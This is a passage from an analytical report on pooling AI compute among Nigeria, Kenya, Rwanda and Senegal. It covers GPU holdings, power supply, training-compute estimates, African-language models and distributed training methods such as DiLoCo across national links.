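| Nigeria | MTN, Ikeja | Company | Unknown | Planned for second phase | First phase open |
| Nigeria | Africa GPU Hub, Lagos | Company | Unknown | Unknown | Running |
| Kenya | iXAfrica, Nairobi | Company | Unknown | Unknown | Running |
| Kenya | Konza data centre | State | Unknown | Unknown | Running |
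| Kenya | Olkaria | Companies | 100 MW, then 1,000 MW | None | Did not proceed |
| Rwanda | Three data centres | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Running |
| Senegal | National supercomputer | State | 0.54 petaflops | Unknown | Installed, current use unclear |
| Senegal | National data centre | State | Unknown | Unknown | Running |

The gaps are partly due to secrecy. Companies have commercial reasons not to reveal how many GPUs they have, and governments may worry about security. But owners of large clusters usually advertise them. The companies behind the South African cluster, for example, announced the number of GPUs (more than 400), the model (Nvidia's B300) and the supplier. If one of the four governments had several hundred recent GPUs, it would probably have announced them too.

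### Machines a government could lend

A government can lend only computing power that it owns or has a contract to use. In the table, that leaves NCAIR's virtual CPUs, whatever the Scaling Hub has bought, Senegal's supercomputer and any GPUs in the state data centres. A reasonable guess is that the four governments together control between a few dozen and a few hundred GPUs. The Gates grant could have paid for 187 at most, and Senegal's supercomputer is about as powerful as one modern server. Universities are unlikely to add many GPUs, since even the University of Cape Town's planned cluster will probably have fewer than 150.

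Kasi Cloud is a borderline case, because Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund, the Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority, is one of its investors. An investor normally gets a share of the profits and perhaps a seat on the board, not free use of the building. The fund could press Kasi to reserve some space for a regional pool, but the other investors would want payment for it, and someone would still have to buy the GPUs.

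Nigerian policy doesn't suggest that the state intends to buy many GPUs. Kashifu Abdullahi heads NITDA, the national IT agency that includes NCAIR. At a conference in Morocco in April 2026, he said that governments should regulate while private companies pay for the equipment, according to TechCabal's *Africa can’t build 54 clouds, and importing one won’t fix it*. Abderrahmane Mounir of Maroc Data Centers, on the same panel, thought governments should invest as well. If Abdullahi's view prevails, companies will own most of the "Nigerian GPUs" in the proposal, and the government will have to rent them before it can share them.

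NCAIR's compilation records more than $1.85 billion in AI-related investment commitments, but the minister warned in it against crediting all the progress to the national strategy. The data centres listed, from Equinix, Kasi and MTN, are company projects. They increase the computing power in Nigeria but may not add to what Nigeria could offer Rwanda.

### Africa and the rest of the world

Abdullahi told the Moroccan conference that Africa has 0.6% of the world's data centre and computing capacity. Techpoint Africa reports 0.6% as Nigeria's share alone, which must be a mistake. If Nigeria's 30 megawatts were 0.6% of the total, the world would have only 5,000 megawatts.

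The five largest African markets (Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa) have less than 500 megawatts of data centre capacity between them, according to TechCabal. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) that the biggest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2 in the United States, had 946 megawatts for its computers alone. That is nearly twice the capacity of the five African markets combined and about eleven times Nigeria's. The consulting firm McKinsey expects African demand to reach 2,000 megawatts by 2030, equivalent to about two sites the size of Colossus 2.

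Cassava is the closest thing Africa has to a large AI operator. It calls its clusters "AI factories", and the 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town are the first. Adil Al Youssefi, who runs the Kenyan business of Cassava's subsidiary Africa Data Centres, also spoke of "a couple of thousand" and called them a drop in the ocean. Tsado and Miller say Cassava's plan with Nvidia is for 12,000 GPUs, but their figure is second-hand. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 12,000 GPUs would need 30 megawatts, about 3% of the power of Colossus 2.

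When Cassava announced the Nvidia deal in March 2025, it named Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria as the next locations after South Africa, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). Rwanda and Senegal were not on the list. It is unclear whether the Nigerian and Kenyan clusters have opened. Once open, each could easily contain more GPUs than all four governments own combined, and the pool's members would be tempted to become Cassava's customers instead of pooling their own GPUs.

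Present demand may be smaller than these comparisons suggest. Tsado and Miller estimate that African researchers and companies will lack 7 million GPU-hours for training over three years. That equals about 270 GPUs running around the clock for the whole period, fewer than the new South African cluster has. Tsado and Miller also report that many data centre operators have under-used racks. Both work to expand African computing, and Tsado sells GPU time, so they have little reason to underestimate the need. The estimate probably leaves out projects, such as a large African language model, that nobody plans because the GPUs aren't available.

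### From installed GPUs to usable hours

A GPU provides 720 GPU-hours in a 30-day month only if it has electricity throughout, which is far from certain in Nigeria. The country's power plants have a combined capacity of 13,000 megawatts, but the grid delivers only 5,000 to 6,000, according to Techpoint Africa. GSMA (2024) reported that outages were still regular across the country. Data centre operators therefore generate much of their own electricity, at a cost of 28 to 33 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

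Kenya is in a better position. It produces more electricity than it consumes at peak, and more than 80% of its energy comes from renewable sources, though faults on local lines can still occur. Rwanda's power plants have a total capacity of only about 406 megawatts. A 100-megawatt AI centre would take a quarter of that (allAfrica reports nearly a third), and Colossus 2 would need more than twice the country's total capacity. Rwanda could supply a 400-GPU cluster, which would need only one megawatt. Comparable figures for Senegal are harder to find, and it is unclear how reliable the supply at Diamniadio is.

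When the grid fails, a well-equipped data centre switches to batteries at once and starts its generators within a minute or so. The GPUs keep running, and the operator pays for fuel. In a university laboratory without generators, the computers stop until the power returns. Training software saves its progress only at intervals, so the laboratory also loses any work done since the last save.

Suppose a site has 400 GPUs and no back-up power. A 30-day month offers 288,000 GPU-hours. The software saves its progress every two hours, so an outage destroys one hour of work on average, and restarting takes another hour. With ten three-hour outages, the site would lose 50 hours, or 20,000 GPU-hours, which is 7% of the month. With sixty half-hour outages, it would still be without power for 30 hours in total, but it would lose 150 hours, or 60,000 GPU-hours, which is 21%. For the same total time without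 power, many short outages therefore waste more computing time than a few long ones. Saving more often would help, though each save also takes time.

Back-up power for those 30 hours would take 30,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $8,400 to $9,900 at the Nigerian rates. The true cost would be higher, because those rates probably assume generators that run much of the time, and an idle generator still costs money. Still, back-up power looks worth buying for GPUs that cost $16 million. But generating all the electricity on site would cost about $200,000 to $240,000 a month, or 70 to 83 cents per GPU-hour.

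The losses grow if several sites train one model and all must stop when one does. If four sites each lost 7% of the month independently, all four would run together about 75% of the time. If each lost 21%, that share would fall to about 39%. Software that lets the remaining sites continue would avoid much of this loss.

Job sharing has an advantage here because a pool can put its GPUs where the electricity is best. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer quoted by allAfrica, recommends building small modular data centres beside geothermal or solar plants to avoid waiting ten years for a better grid. A few hundred shared GPUs next to the power plants at Olkaria would use about a hundredth of the electricity that Microsoft and G42 wanted for their first phase, but Nigeria would have to accept that the best site might be in Kenya.

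## Which AI work is too large for one of these countries?

A few hundred GPUs are far more than most African-language projects have needed, but not nearly enough to train a model like those behind ChatGPT. Camara says the four countries would together develop models that none of them could develop alone. That is true of a fairly narrow range of models, which a rough calculation can identify.

### The size of a training run

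Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, in the format computers use for decimals. For a large language model, a simple rule gives the approximate total:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the stored numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text, counted again each time the model goes through them. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the GPU uses two operations, multiplying the parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total. It then works backwards from the error in the prediction, using two operations to calculate how the parameter should change and two more to carry the error back to the previous layer.

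The rule leaves out some smaller calculations, along with trial runs, crashes and any later training. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the rule counts only the parameters in that part.

Under the rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If a GPU completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs 500,000 GPU-hours. That is about 21 days on 1,000 GPUs, or nearly seven months on 100.

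The assumed speed is slightly optimistic. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 8 billion parameters or more at 3.1 to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per Nvidia H100 GPU, and the total operations fit the rule to within about 10%. Full-scale training can take much more GPU time. Meta reported 1.3 million GPU-hours for Llama 3 8B, which closely resembles the example and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the estimate of 500,000 GPU-hours is closer to a minimum than a forecast.

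### The largest models

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a leading model of that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take the same 1,000 GPUs about 40 years.

The figure is probably too low for the leading models of late 2026. Colossus 2 has enough power for about 380,000 GPUs at 2.5 kilowatts each. At the speed in the example, those GPUs would finish the run in 38 days, and newer chips would finish sooner on the same power. Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, but a developer with such a site has little reason to limit a run to 38 days.

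Strong open models fall in between. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024. That would take 1,000 GPUs nearly four months, and the resulting model would now be two years out of date.

### N-ATLAS

NCAIR already has its own language model, N-ATLAS, which took very little compute to train. It developed the model with a Nigerian company, Awarri Technologies, and Tijani released it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. N-ATLAS covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. According to Open Source For You's *Nigeria unveils open source N-ATLAS AI model to champion African languages* (2025), the developers built its text model on Llama 3 8B and its speech recognition on OpenAI's Whisper Small. Meta had therefore already done most of the computation needed for the text model.

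The developers then fine-tuned the text model, continuing its training on a small set of examples of the behaviour they wanted. The model's documentation, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, gives 391,956,264 training tokens but no hardware or training time. By the rule, one pass through that text takes 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 13 GPU-hours. Ten passes would take one server with eight GPUs less than a day. Training a base model like the one in the example takes about 38,000 times as many operations as one pass.

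The examples came partly from existing public collections and Nigerian news sites. The developers used Google Translate and OpenAI's models for translation, and people checked the results. The final collection had about 200,000 examples in each of the three Nigerian languages and 318,000 in English.

The fine-tuning helped a good deal. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), an evaluation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares N-ATLAS with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B on seven kinds of task. The average score out of 100 rose from 28.9 to 44.1 in Hausa, from 27.7 to 38.7 in Igbo and from 24.4 to 38.4 in Yoruba. When the prompt included a few solved examples, N-ATLAS scored 54.6 in Hausa but 72.1 in English. It still did poorly at reading comprehension in Yoruba, scoring 39.4 on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25. Awarri's human raters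 also gave Yoruba the lowest rating, 2.69 out of 5.

It is harder to tell how many people use the model. *FG, partners unveil pan-African AI platform to promote indigenous languages* (Nnamani, 2026) reports that Awarri's chief executive, Silas Adekunle, claimed about 5,000 developers since the launch. The model's Hugging Face page has shown 259 downloads in a month, so most of the 5,000 may have only signed up or tried it once. The licence requires any organisation with more than 1,000 active users to negotiate a commercial agreement, so the model is not "open source" in the usual sense.

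### ATLAS Umoja AI

In July 2026 Tijani announced ATLAS Umoja AI as the expansion of N-ATLAS to the rest of the continent. Besides the five governments, which include Nigeria and Kenya, GSMA (2026) lists four companies as partners: Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. They plan to share expertise, datasets and good practice. The launch announcement did not specify a base model, an amount of compute or a target for the first release, and there are no results from a jointly trained model yet.

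ATLAS Umoja has inherited the activities of an earlier GSMA effort, *The African AI Languages Model Project*. Under GSMA's (2025) terms for participants, one of that project's four working groups was to deal with barriers to "scaled compute". The first releases needed little compute. GSMA and the French company Pleias launched CommonLingua, which identifies which of 61 African languages a text is written in, to help people find and sort training text. It has 2 million parameters, one four-thousandth as many as Llama 3 8B. Techpoint Africa also reports a Swahili reasoning model, which developers built with MeetKai Zambia and demonstrated in Barcelona in 2026.

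So far, the governments in ATLAS Umoja have mainly agreed to pool knowledge and text. Rwanda and Senegal could contribute Kinyarwanda and Wolof text without owning any GPUs.

### What African-language models have needed

Most of the jobs for which researchers have published their GPU use could be done on one server. The last column of the table shows how long each job would take on eight GPUs of the kind its developers used. The times for N-ATLAS, MzansiLM and the new 8-billion-parameter model are calculated using the example's speed.

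| Work | Hardware | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM, small model from scratch | Not given | About 10 | Just over an hour |
| N-ATLAS text model, one pass | Not given | About 13 | Under 2 hours |
| Phi-4, speech recognition in one language | 4 A100s | 24 | 3 hours |
| Sunflower 14B, adapted to Ugandan languages | 4 H200s | 24 | 3 hours |
| Sunflower 32B, adapted to Ugandan languages | 8 H200s | 64 | 8 hours |
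| Whisper, speech recognition in six languages | 8 A100s | 632 | 3 days |
| Llama 8B, adapted to 20 African languages | 64 H100s | 1,156 | 6 days |
| Qwen 14B, adapted to 20 African languages | 64 H100s | 1,990 | 10 days |
| New 8-billion-parameter model, 15 trillion tokens | Hypothetical | 500,000 | 7 years |

Sunflower is the clearest case of one country managing alone. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) adapted two models from the Chinese Qwen 3 series to Ugandan languages. They scanned out-of-print books, transcribed over 500 hours of talk radio and collected proverbs and dictionaries. Sunflower translated better than the commercial models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages, though newer commercial models may have closed that gap. A few dozen GPU-hours of training can teach a model a language but add much less to its general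 knowledge. Sunflower 32B scored 41.7 on general knowledge questions in three African languages, while GPT-4o scored 64.8.

Yu and colleagues used more compute and aimed to improve reasoning as well as language. Adapting Qwen 14B raised its average score on a set of school mathematics problems, mostly in African languages, from 20.8 to 37.4. The choice of training text mattered more than model size. When they trained a 12-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text alone, its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding code, mathematics and translated material raised the score to 30.9.

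Speech recognition is also small enough for one country. Muchai, Chege and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi, trained three existing models on Swahili and five languages with little recorded speech (*How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, 2026). Accuracy largely levelled off after about 150 hours of recordings per language, so a bigger cluster would not have helped them much. Other developers have managed with donated computing time. *DONDO* (2026), which presents speech models for 27 African language varieties, acknowledges compute credits from Hugging Face.

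Training a small model from scratch also takes little computing power. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents a 125-million-parameter model for South African languages. By the rule, five passes through its 3.8 billion training tokens would take about 10 GPU-hours, though perhaps several times that in practice, since small models use GPUs less efficiently. The South African startup Vambo AI released a larger model, MORENA, in October 2026. According to *Vambo AI Releases MORENA, a 1.5B Open-Weight Model Trained From Scratch* (Whitehead, 2026), it has 1.5 billion parameters and covers 12 African languages. Vambo's GPU use is not public, but training a model of that size on 100 billion tokens would take only about 625 GPU-hours.

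These figures mostly cover successful final runs, but research involves many other runs. *EstLLM* (2026), a project to adapt open models to Estonian, gives a rare full account. Its two main runs took about 26,000 GPU-hours on the Finnish supercomputer Lumi, out of roughly 100,000 for all experiments. If the ratio was similar for Yu and colleagues, their four larger models would have taken about 23,000 GPU-hours with experiments included. That is four months on one server or ten days on 100 GPUs. A single server would be too little for a country doing this kind of research, because researchers would wait months to learn which training text works best.

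The GPU-hours announced in Nairobi are enough for work of this kind. The average share of 11,500 GPU-hours is about ten times what the final Llama 8B run used, or perhaps three times on older chips.

### Too little text for a large model

The countries would run short of text for an African-language model of the size in the example long before they ran short of GPUs. Yu and colleagues gathered about 19 billion tokens of text in the 20 African languages for which they could find the most. The example needs 15 trillion, nearly 800 times as many. They found 2.9 billion tokens in Swahili, 500 million in Hausa, 481 million in Kinyarwanda, 318 million in Igbo, 258 million in Yoruba and only 18 million in Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal.

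Training a model with 8 billion parameters once on all 19 billion tokens would take about 630 GPU-hours. To use 500,000 GPU-hours, the four countries would have to train it mostly on English, French and other languages with plenty of text. Meta and Alibaba have already trained such models and released them for free. The countries may still have reasons to repeat the work, such as control over what goes into the model, but improving its Hausa is a weak reason.

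Machines can produce some of the missing text. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to translate 324 million tokens into 17 African languages. The four countries could do the same on a larger scale with an open model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter because the model isn't being trained, so generating 100 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations. GPUs are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so at an assumed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job would take about 18,000 GPU-hours.

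Translation on this scale would suit a pool particularly well because each site could translate its own batch of documents without contacting the others. Slow links between countries would hardly matter. The drawback is that if a model translates badly into Wolof, the new model would learn from a large amount of faulty text. People who speak the language would have to check samples, and the number of available speakers may limit the work more than the number of GPUs.

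### Answering millions of users

Running a finished model can take more GPUs than adapting it did, but speech models need little computing power. Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University's African campus and elsewhere, found in *WaxalNet* that one of their models transcribed speech about four times faster than people speak, using a single thread of an ordinary processor. A more accurate version took four to five times as long as the recording. A clinic could run the faster model on an office computer without a GPU.

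Chatbots are more expensive, and African languages add to the cost. Developers choose a model's tokens, the pieces it splits text into, mainly from the languages with the most text, so a sentence in Amharic or Yoruba takes more tokens than the same sentence in English. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measures the effect across 20 African languages. In the worst case, N'Ko on GPT-5, the same content cost 8.9 times as much as in English. Even with the best available tokenizer, from Google's Gemma 4, the African languages needed 2.38 times as many tokens as English on average.

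Suppose 10 million people a day each exchange text that would take 1,000 tokens in English with an 8-billion-parameter model. At the Gemma average, that is 23.8 billion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations a day. At 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 44 GPUs could handle the work if it arrived evenly through the day. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, the service would need about 130 GPUs.

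A heavily used public chatbot would permanently occupy most of the GPUs a single government is likely to own. Pooling would help only a little, because the time zones of Dakar and Nairobi are three hours apart and their busy periods overlap. N-ATLAS is nowhere near that level of use, but a successful public chatbot could leave a country with no GPUs to lend.

### What a pool would add

One country can already adapt open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, train speech recognition and translation systems, and build small models from scratch. Each final run takes between an hour and ten days on one modern server. At the $40,000 per GPU used earlier, a server with eight GPUs costs roughly $320,000, which any of the four governments could probably afford. A country without a server could borrow time on a partner's, so job sharing would mostly be a convenience here.

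A country with 100 GPUs could complete about 3 × 10²³ operations in a three-month run, enough to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Four such countries, with 400 GPUs together, could complete about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Only the pool could finish work between those two figures in three months, and the 8-billion-parameter example falls in that range. Training that model would take the pool about 52 days at the assumed speed, or four and a half months if the run went as Meta's did. So Camara's claim can be true for a model roughly equal to one that Meta released in April 2024. The pool would also have to train it across sites, unless all 400 GPUs were at one site.

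The pool's more useful contribution to research may be speed. A hundred GPUs in one place, open to all four countries, would cut the trial runs needed for a good Hausa or Kinyarwanda model from months to days. The rest of the time would go to producing and checking new training text.

Training a model like DeepSeek V3 would take nearly ten months on 400 GPUs, which puts it just out of reach. The leading models are much further out of reach. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is about 400 times what the pool could complete in three months, and it would take more than three years even on the 12,000 GPUs that Cassava reportedly plans for the whole continent.

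## Can one model be trained on computers in several countries?

Yes, several groups have done it, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They used newer methods that exchange far less data than the one data centres normally use, and the links between the four countries look fast enough for these methods. The usual method would leave GPUs in Dakar or Nairobi idle most of the time. Unequal clusters and sites that drop out would probably cause more trouble than slow links.

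### Ordinary training over a long link

Large clusters normally use data-parallel training. Every group of GPUs holds an identical copy of the model, and one training step goes like this:

1. Each group takes a different batch of text and predicts its tokens.
2. From the errors, it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that each parameter needs.
3. The groups send one another their gradients and average them.
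4. Every group applies the same averaged change, so the copies stay identical.

No group can start the next step until the average arrives. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) write in *Agora* that the links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, so the pause there is short. Links between countries are much slower, which makes the pause longer.

Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters and the gradient takes two bytes for each. A site then has to send 16 gigabytes, or 128 gigabits, at every step. Over a link of 10 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), that takes 12.8 seconds. If the GPUs need 10 seconds to compute the step, they are waiting for 56% of the 22.8-second total. If the sites exchanged data only once every 500 steps, the GPUs would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 12.8, which is about 0.3% of the time.

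The example assumes that the training run has the whole link to itself, that there is no delay, and that each gradient crosses the link once. In practice, the sites usually pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, and with four sites each would send one and a half times as much data. Software can save some time by sending gradients while the GPUs are still computing.

A ten-second step is also longer than usual, because at the speed assumed earlier, 100 GPUs would process about 8 million tokens in that time. With a more typical 1 million tokens per site, the computing would take 1.2 seconds per step, and the GPUs would spend 91% of their time waiting. Exchanging data only every 500 steps would cut the waiting to 2%.

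### DiLoCo

Sites that train separately for 500 steps end up with different models, so they need a good way to merge them. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes one, called "Distributed Low-Communication" training, and most later work on cross-site training builds on it.

Every site starts a round with the same parameters. It trains on its own text for several hundred "inner" steps, without contacting the others, and then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The sites average these differences. With k sites:

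average difference = [(old − new₁) + (old − new₂) + … + (old − newₖ)] / k

An "outer" update then changes the shared parameters, every site receives the result, and the next round begins. If a parameter started at 1.00 and four sites moved it to 1.06, 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12, simple averaging would set it to 1.09. DiLoCo also adds part of the movement from earlier rounds, so if the parameter had been rising for some time, it would end up above 1.09. This addition matters because simple averaging did poorly in the tests.

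The main experiment used a model of 150 million parameters and eight workers, each standing for a separate site. Each worker took 64,000 steps and exchanged updates with the others every 500 steps, or 128 times in all. The final model had a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of text and computation reached 15.30. A single worker that took all the steps one after another reached 14.72 but needed eight times as long.

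Douillard and colleagues then tested worse conditions. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%, and randomly dropping half of the updates raised it by at most 2.1%.

Giving each worker a different kind of text made little difference to the final result. That is encouraging for the four countries, since Senegal could train on Wolof text and Rwanda on Kinyarwanda without sending the text abroad. But the researchers had sorted a single web collection into groups of similar documents, and those groups probably differ much less than two languages do.

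One weakness was that the largest model had only 400 million parameters, a twentieth of the 8 billion in the example. Gains from adding workers also shrank after the eighth, but a pool of four countries would not reach that number unless each country had several sites.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original version the sites still send the whole model in one burst, and the GPUs wait while it travels. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, had the sites exchange a few layers at a time, continue training during the transfer, and round each number they sent to four bits.

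In their longest comparison, the researchers used both methods to train a model of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Two sites using the new streaming method exchanged 11 terabytes in total, compared with 4,418 terabytes for ordinary training. The two models were equally good at predicting text. On three tests of knowledge and common sense, the streaming model scored slightly higher on two and 2.3 points lower on the third. The researchers estimated that over a 1 Gbit/s link, the ordinary run would take more than six weeks and the streaming run less than nine hours.

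In simulations of models with up to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s at every size to keep the GPUs computing 95% of the time, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Bigger models did not need a faster link because each step takes longer to compute, which leaves more time to send data. The simulations left out the links inside each data centre, so real runs would do somewhat worse.

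### Training across continents

Prime Intellect, an American company, tried the original method over real long-distance links in the autumn of 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. The company used up to 112 H100 GPUs in up to eight data centres across North America, Europe and Asia, connected by links of 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s.

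Each server trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, before exchanging an update with eight bits per parameter. With servers on all three continents, a typical exchange took nearly eight minutes, so the GPUs were computing 83% of the time. With servers in the United States only, they were computing 96% of the time. Some links slowed down suddenly for no apparent reason, so the team's software kept measuring them and changed the order in which servers passed data around the ring.

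INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's first Llama models, which also trained on about 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. INTELLECT-1's score is respectable, but Prime Intellect did not train the same model on the same text in one data centre, so it is hard to tell how much the distance between computers lowered its score.

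Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Covenant-72B*, training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. By the rule for training operations, the run needed about two-thirds as many operations as the 8-billion-parameter example.

The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. Out of every 4,096 changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest, at two bits each plus their positions, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were working about 94.5% of the time.

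The speed of the links is less clear. Lidin and colleagues give the limits as 500 "Mb/s" for downloads and 110 for uploads, which would normally mean megabits. But each participant had to download a compressed update of about 2 gigabytes from every other participant. With 20 participants, doing that in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbit/s. The figures make sense if the unit was megabytes, which would put the download limit at 4 Gbit/s. That is roughly what INTELLECT-1's best links carried, and far more than an ordinary office connection carries.

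Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly higher than the 65.6% scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible ending to a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. The two models were trained on different text, and collections of web text have improved since 2023, which probably gave Covenant-72B an advantage.

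The best controlled evidence comes from Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version, using eight groups of chips, with ordinary training on the same data. The results matched for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In the longest run, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training. A noticeable loss of quality at 8 billion parameters therefore seems unlikely, although these tests used far less text than the 15 trillion tokens in the example.

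Some later stages of training suit scattered machines even better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which each site can do alone with a fairly recent copy of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model this way across a global network that anyone could join. The four countries could use this method to improve an open model's reasoning in Hausa or Swahili, if they had enough problems with answers that software could check.

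### Fitting the model at each site

DiLoCo and its successors divide the training text between sites, but each site normally has to hold the whole model. During training, that takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take four bytes each, and the usual training method keeps two running averages that take another eight. The GPUs also need working memory for the text they are processing.

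An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes. That is too much for one H100, which has 80, but it fits easily on a server with eight. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150 gigabytes, which is probably why each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide eight of Nvidia's larger B200s.

DiLoCo needs another eight bytes of memory per parameter to store the old shared parameters and their movement in earlier rounds. Jaghouar and colleagues kept these in the servers' ordinary memory, so they took up no space on the GPUs.

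The memory rule limits what a pool can gain. Training DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 10,700 gigabytes of memory. Four sites with 100 H100s each have 32,000 gigabytes in total but only 8,000 per site, so they could not train a model of that size with DiLoCo, even with unlimited time.

Avraham and colleagues got around this rule in July 2026 by splitting Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, into seven stages. Each contributor's machine held only one stage. Text passed through the stages in order, and corrections passed back in reverse. To make this work over ordinary internet connections, they compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Contributors supplied 330 machines over 40 days, mostly with consumer GPUs, and the model learned almost as well as a reference model trained in one place.

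The network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s with the same theoretical computing power would have. That loss is worth accepting for volunteers whose GPUs could not otherwise take part, but at 8 billion parameters the four countries would give up a third of their computing power for no benefit, because a single server can hold the whole model.

### Unequal clusters and lost sites

The basic form of DiLoCo would waste most of the hardware in the hypothetical pool with clusters of 100, 200, 300 and 400 GPUs. If every site does the same amount of work per round, the largest cluster finishes in a quarter of the time the smallest needs, then waits. The pool would do only as much work as four clusters of 100 GPUs, so 600 of its 1,000 GPUs would add nothing.

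The simplest remedy is to give larger clusters larger batches of text. Decoupled DiLoCo, the version in Google's 2026 tests, uses a central program that merges updates without waiting for every site. The program allows a short grace period for updates that are nearly ready and gives more weight to those from sites that have processed more text.

The Google team tried this on a mixture of two types of its own chips and added random variation. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. When the program waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it did not wait, they worked all the time, and the text scores were about the same (55.3 against 54.4). Without the grace period the score fell to 51.4, so the details of the merging matter. The 18% gap is small compared with the fourfold difference in the example.

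Losing a site altogether is more serious. When 4 of INTELLECT-1's 12 servers disappeared at once, training became so unstable that the team went back to a saved copy. In a pool with one site per country, a single cable break or power failure could remove a quarter of the pool.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated a pool of that shape, with four sites and a central hub. The main tests used a tiny network of 22,000 parameters. When each site missed 2% of the rounds, the final error rose by 0.8%, which could be due to chance. When each missed about a quarter, the error rose by 6.7% if the outages were short and by 15.9% if they were long. The effect was smaller for a small language model early in training. Its loss was about 2% higher when sites missed a fifth of the rounds, and long outages did hardly more harm than short ones. These models are so small that the percentages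 are weak evidence about an 8-billion-parameter run, but a week offline still seems a greater concern than an hour.

A site that has dropped out of training can download the current model before it rejoins. Machines that joined the INTELLECT-1 training run late did this in 30 to 60 minutes, while the others paused.

Software mistakes can do more damage than outages. In one of Reddy's simulations, each site applied a slightly different rounded version of the four-bit updates. The sites' copies of the model drifted apart, and after 640 rounds the error was 86% higher than with a perfect link. The problem disappeared when the hub used the same rounded numbers as the sites. A four-country team would do better to start from published code that has already worked in a long training run than to write its own.

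### Cables and research networks

Submarine cables such as SAT-3 and ACE land in both Dakar and Lagos, on the Atlantic coast. Abuja connects to them overland through Lagos. Nairobi connects overland to the cables at Mombasa, and Kigali, in landlocked Rwanda, depends on land routes through neighbouring countries. Connecting west to east is difficult because the older cables run along one side of the continent or the other, so data from Lagos to Nairobi usually goes through Europe or South Africa. A newer cable, Meta's 2Africa, is designed to circle most of the continent, with landings in Senegal, Nigeria and Kenya.

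Universities have their own networks. WACREN, the West and Central African Research and Education Network, covers Nigeria and Senegal. The UbuntuNet Alliance covers eastern and southern Africa, and its members include Kenya's KENET and Rwanda's RwEdNet. According to GÉANT, the European research network that works with WACREN and UbuntuNet, UbuntuNet had equipment in Nairobi and Kigali by about 2014.

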